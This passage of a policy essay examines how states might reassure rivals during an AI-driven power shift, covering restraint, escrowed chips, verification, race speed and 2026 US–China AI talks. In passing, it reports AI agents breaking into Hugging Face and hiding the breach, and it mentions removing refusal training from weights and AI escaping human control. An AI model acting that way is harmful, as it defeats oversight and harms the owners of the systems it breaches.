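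The obstacle is the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest divide in two. The "power shift problem" is that the United States might outgrow the penalties that restrain it today. The "type shift problem" is that its intentions might change, either after an election or once domination looks possible. (In game theory, a state's "type" is the set of characteristics that others can't observe, such as how much it wants to dominate them.)

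A state can try to prove its good intentions with a costly signal, an action that a state with bad intentions would be less willing to take. Spending money alone doesn't work. An aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked, because it expects to dominate everyone if left alone long enough, so it will pay any price a peaceful state would. Spreading the payments over time doesn't help either.

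A public promise is somewhat better, because it penalizes only a state that breaks its word. In Patell and Guest's model, the promise restrains an aggressive state if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what the state would gain from domination. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other governments might no longer be able to.

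Patell and Guest call the stronger alternative a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes domination difficult or impossible. The United States might build AI that lacks the ability to design decisive weapons, or AI that refuses to do so no matter who asks. Developers can't yet make a model refuse reliably, and a harmless-looking scientific discovery might have military uses. A model that refuses to design weapons might also help build a successor that would design them, so each generation would have to insist on passing the restriction to the next. They warn that this could make mistakes in an AI's goals very hard to correct.

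### Giving Congress more control over war

One of the more practical measures would make it harder for a US president to launch a surprise attack alone. Presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress first. They report to Congress within 48 hours and are supposed to stop within 60 days, but administrations have argued that some operations, such as the 2011 air strikes on Libya, don't count as "hostilities".

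Patell and Guest suggest a law that would at least require the president to consult Congress before using force against another country. A stronger law would give Congress more say in the decision. An attack would then need the support of more people, and a president who defied Congress would suffer more political damage. Foreign governments could read the law and watch whether presidents obeyed it.

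The wording would matter a lot. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Covert action is another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances a president can notify only eight congressional leaders. Patell and Guest suggest tightening these rules too.

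This would be useful but weak reassurance, because Congress might support the attack, and a president with overwhelming power might ignore Congress. New rules for AI-designed weapons could also convince a rival that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest accept that no single measure of this kind would be enough, but they hope that several together might be.

### Chips as a deposit

A more speculative measure is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the owner loses if it breaks an agreement. If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips. The United States would keep a large number of them in a country it didn't control and use them remotely for as long as it kept the agreement. If it tried to subjugate a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.

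The deposit would have to be worth at least as much as domination. The ten American data centers in the earlier table cost about $128 billion in total. That would be a huge deposit by today's standards, but a government that expected to dominate the world might willingly give it up. Unlike losing money, losing chips would reduce the computing power that made the United States dangerous, so their value as a deposit might rise as AI improved, though they would be less useful once the AI had finished designing the weapons.

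An aggressive United States could also try to take the chips back by force. The host might destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once. That would be harder, but a state with a decisive advantage might manage it.

Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to detect an attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. Making a weapon switch itself off outside a permitted area is easier, because it only has to detect its own location. But a rival would still worry about any weapons without such locks. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept measures like these today, and they aren't sure that it should.

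### When restraint can work

In Patell and Guest's model, a rival stays at peace if the chance that the United States will turn on it is no higher than what it would lose in a war divided by what it would lose by being dominated. If it would lose 20 units in a war and 100 by being dominated, the limit is 20%. Patell and Guest assume that a preventive war would end the danger for good. A rival that expected war only to delay the danger would tolerate a higher risk.

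Suppose the rival is certain that the United States will get a decisive strategic advantage and sees a 50% chance that the United States would abuse it. Restraint would have to cut that chance to 20%, which would be very difficult.

Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 70% chance that the United States will get one. The overall danger is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 25%. This is still above the limit, but the United States only has to lower the 50% figure to 40%. The numbers are illustrative, but this is why Patell and Guest think restraint is far more promising when rivals are unsure about the technology.

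The argument for restraint is convincing for rivals that are unsure of the danger. But a rival that is already sure of the danger is the most likely to attack, and restraint would do the least to dissuade that rival.

### Preventing the shift

States could also agree not to build the AI that would shift the balance of power. Katzke and Futerman propose not building superintelligence at all. If the race is a trust dilemma, as Katzke argues, the main task is to create trust between the states involved.

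Patell and Guest explain that a rival would have to verify that the AI systems it could see were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even the visible systems would be hard to verify, because anyone with the model weights can cheaply undo training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. An inspection would have to show how the model behaves and that nobody has changed it since. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track most of a country's large-scale compute. Devices built into AI chips could enforce some limits automatically, but they may take several years to develop.

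A ban on large training runs would probably be easier to verify than a promise about how a finished model will behave, but it would also give up more of AI's benefits.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. Nuclear weapons depend on a narrow set of visible facilities, but military and civilian AI are often the same technology, and civilian AI is spread throughout the economy. Inspectors who could see enough to verify a limit would also see a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this an arms control "dead zone".

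One proposal is a "cartel" of leading states and AI companies that would make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. Its members might use different hardware for the two, or watermarks that inspectors could check. Companies could gain by joining, because governments might pay more for approved systems and shut other suppliers out of profitable markets.

This could reduce false alarms about military AI, but it wouldn't stop a rival from fearing a compounding lead. A civilian model that automates AI research could widen the gap without running on a military computer. A rival worried about this would want limits on the civilian model too, which brings back the problem the cartel was supposed to avoid.

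### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programs with Fuhrmann, argues in the RAND collection that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows how close anyone else is. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced repeated crises under deep uncertainty. Moving quickly and openly would shorten this period. She assumes that governments could see signs of progress such as test results and compute use.

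Kreps also thinks AGI itself could reduce misunderstandings. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. Each would run its own system, but they could agree on common methods for testing assumptions and reporting results. She admits that an open country might lose out to a secretive one.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger. Competition tempts companies to cut corners on safety and security. In 2025 they gave outside testers a few days or weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change. He adds that companies were far from ready to stop a determined government from stealing their models.

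They also disagree about how long the dangerous period will be. Kreps expects AGI in 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

Kreps's argument makes sense if the yearly risk stays the same. If each year of uncertainty brings a 2% chance of a mistaken attack, the total risk is about 33% over twenty years but about 10% over five. But if racing raised the yearly risk to 8%, five years would be slightly more dangerous than twenty years at 2%.

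Speed would probably raise the incentive to attack because it makes the commitment problem worse, as in the earlier example of a sudden decline. Most of the benefits Kreps describes come from openness, which reduces the problem of private information, and a slower race could be open too. Her warning about a long, secretive race is better founded than her case for speed.

### Preparing to come second

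Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". It combines the promise not to attack the other side's AI with better intelligence about AI progress, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. The United States would protect its AI industry from attack and improve its cybersecurity, infrastructure and ability to recover from disasters. The country would also keep several ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

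Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to help some fields much sooner than others. In that case, neither side would face a single moment when it had to attack or be dominated. The more urgent dangers would be terrorists with AI-designed diseases, or AI systems that escape human control. He may be right, but gradual shifts in power are also the easiest for states to bargain over. His strategy also needs to work if the shift is sudden, and he offers less evidence that it would.

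The "AGI Rideout" strategy of Frelinger and Mueller at RAND has a similar aim. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, instead of launching missiles at the first warning. Under AGI Rideout, a country would prepare to withstand a rival's lead, so that coming second would not be a disaster.

The declining state can prepare on its own, without having to trust its rival. In the earlier bargaining example, a small limit on the rising state's future strength was enough to keep the peace, and the declining state's preparations could have the same effect. But preparation helps less if the declining state expects AI to let its rival win without losses, because the declining state won't know what to prepare for.

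### When one measure undermines another

Hardening data centers is the clearest case of a measure that may backfire. If a data center survives an attack, its owner can also use it to continue a bid for dominance, and the rival loses its last means of stopping that bid. Missile submarines, by contrast, protected a country's ability to retaliate without giving it a way to disarm its enemy, so both sides could hide theirs and feel safer.

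The rival may also attack before the protection is ready. In the strike example, attacking now is worth 0.1. If hardening will cut the chance of success from 50% to 20% within a year, the same strike will then be worth −0.5. A government that would otherwise have waited for better evidence therefore has a reason to attack before the hardening is finished.

| Measure | How it discourages an attack | How it can backfire |
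|---|---|---|
| Hardening and hiding data centers | Makes success less likely | Removes the vulnerability that reassured the rival |
| Threatening retaliation | Raises the cost of attacking | Makes promises of restraint harder to believe |
| Keeping chips abroad | Gives others something to seize | Puts the chips where an attacker may reach them more easily |
| Allowing inspections | Corrects false alarms | Reveals targets and secrets |
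| Keeping up with the rival | Reduces the fear of falling behind | Speeds up the race |

Governments could reduce some of these conflicts by combining measures. A country that disperses its data centers could tell its rival beforehand and accept limits on their total compute. Hardening would then protect a program whose size the rival could check. But the two countries would have to agree on the limits first, and either might start hardening during the talks.

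### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese negotiators held their first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping later that month, the two governments announced further talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements, in which the United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026".

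In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Before leaving for China, he said the two sides would advance their AI dialogue in Shenzhen, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more broadly, reporting that he told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It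 isn't clear whether this meeting was the promised exchange. By 21 November, neither government was known to have announced a separate session.

The agreement on human control does little about preventive war, because a president who ordered an attack on a rival's data centers would be a human making a military decision. The incident channel is more relevant, because a quick warning could prevent a mistaken response to an AI incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives the example of nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide the breach. If agents like these entered a Chinese network, Beijing might think that Washington had sent them. But a government caught committing sabotage would also call it an accident, so the warning would need to include evidence.

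Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support, but he still saw some value in the talks as a way to build confidence. Patell and Guest also think talks alone offer weak reassurance, but that regular meetings can help governments notice changing intentions and negotiate stronger commitments.

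The two countries have not limited the AI they build or promised not to attack each other's AI programs. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. China threatened countermeasures, and the summit ended without a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC that the competition wouldn't affect the agreement on military AI, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
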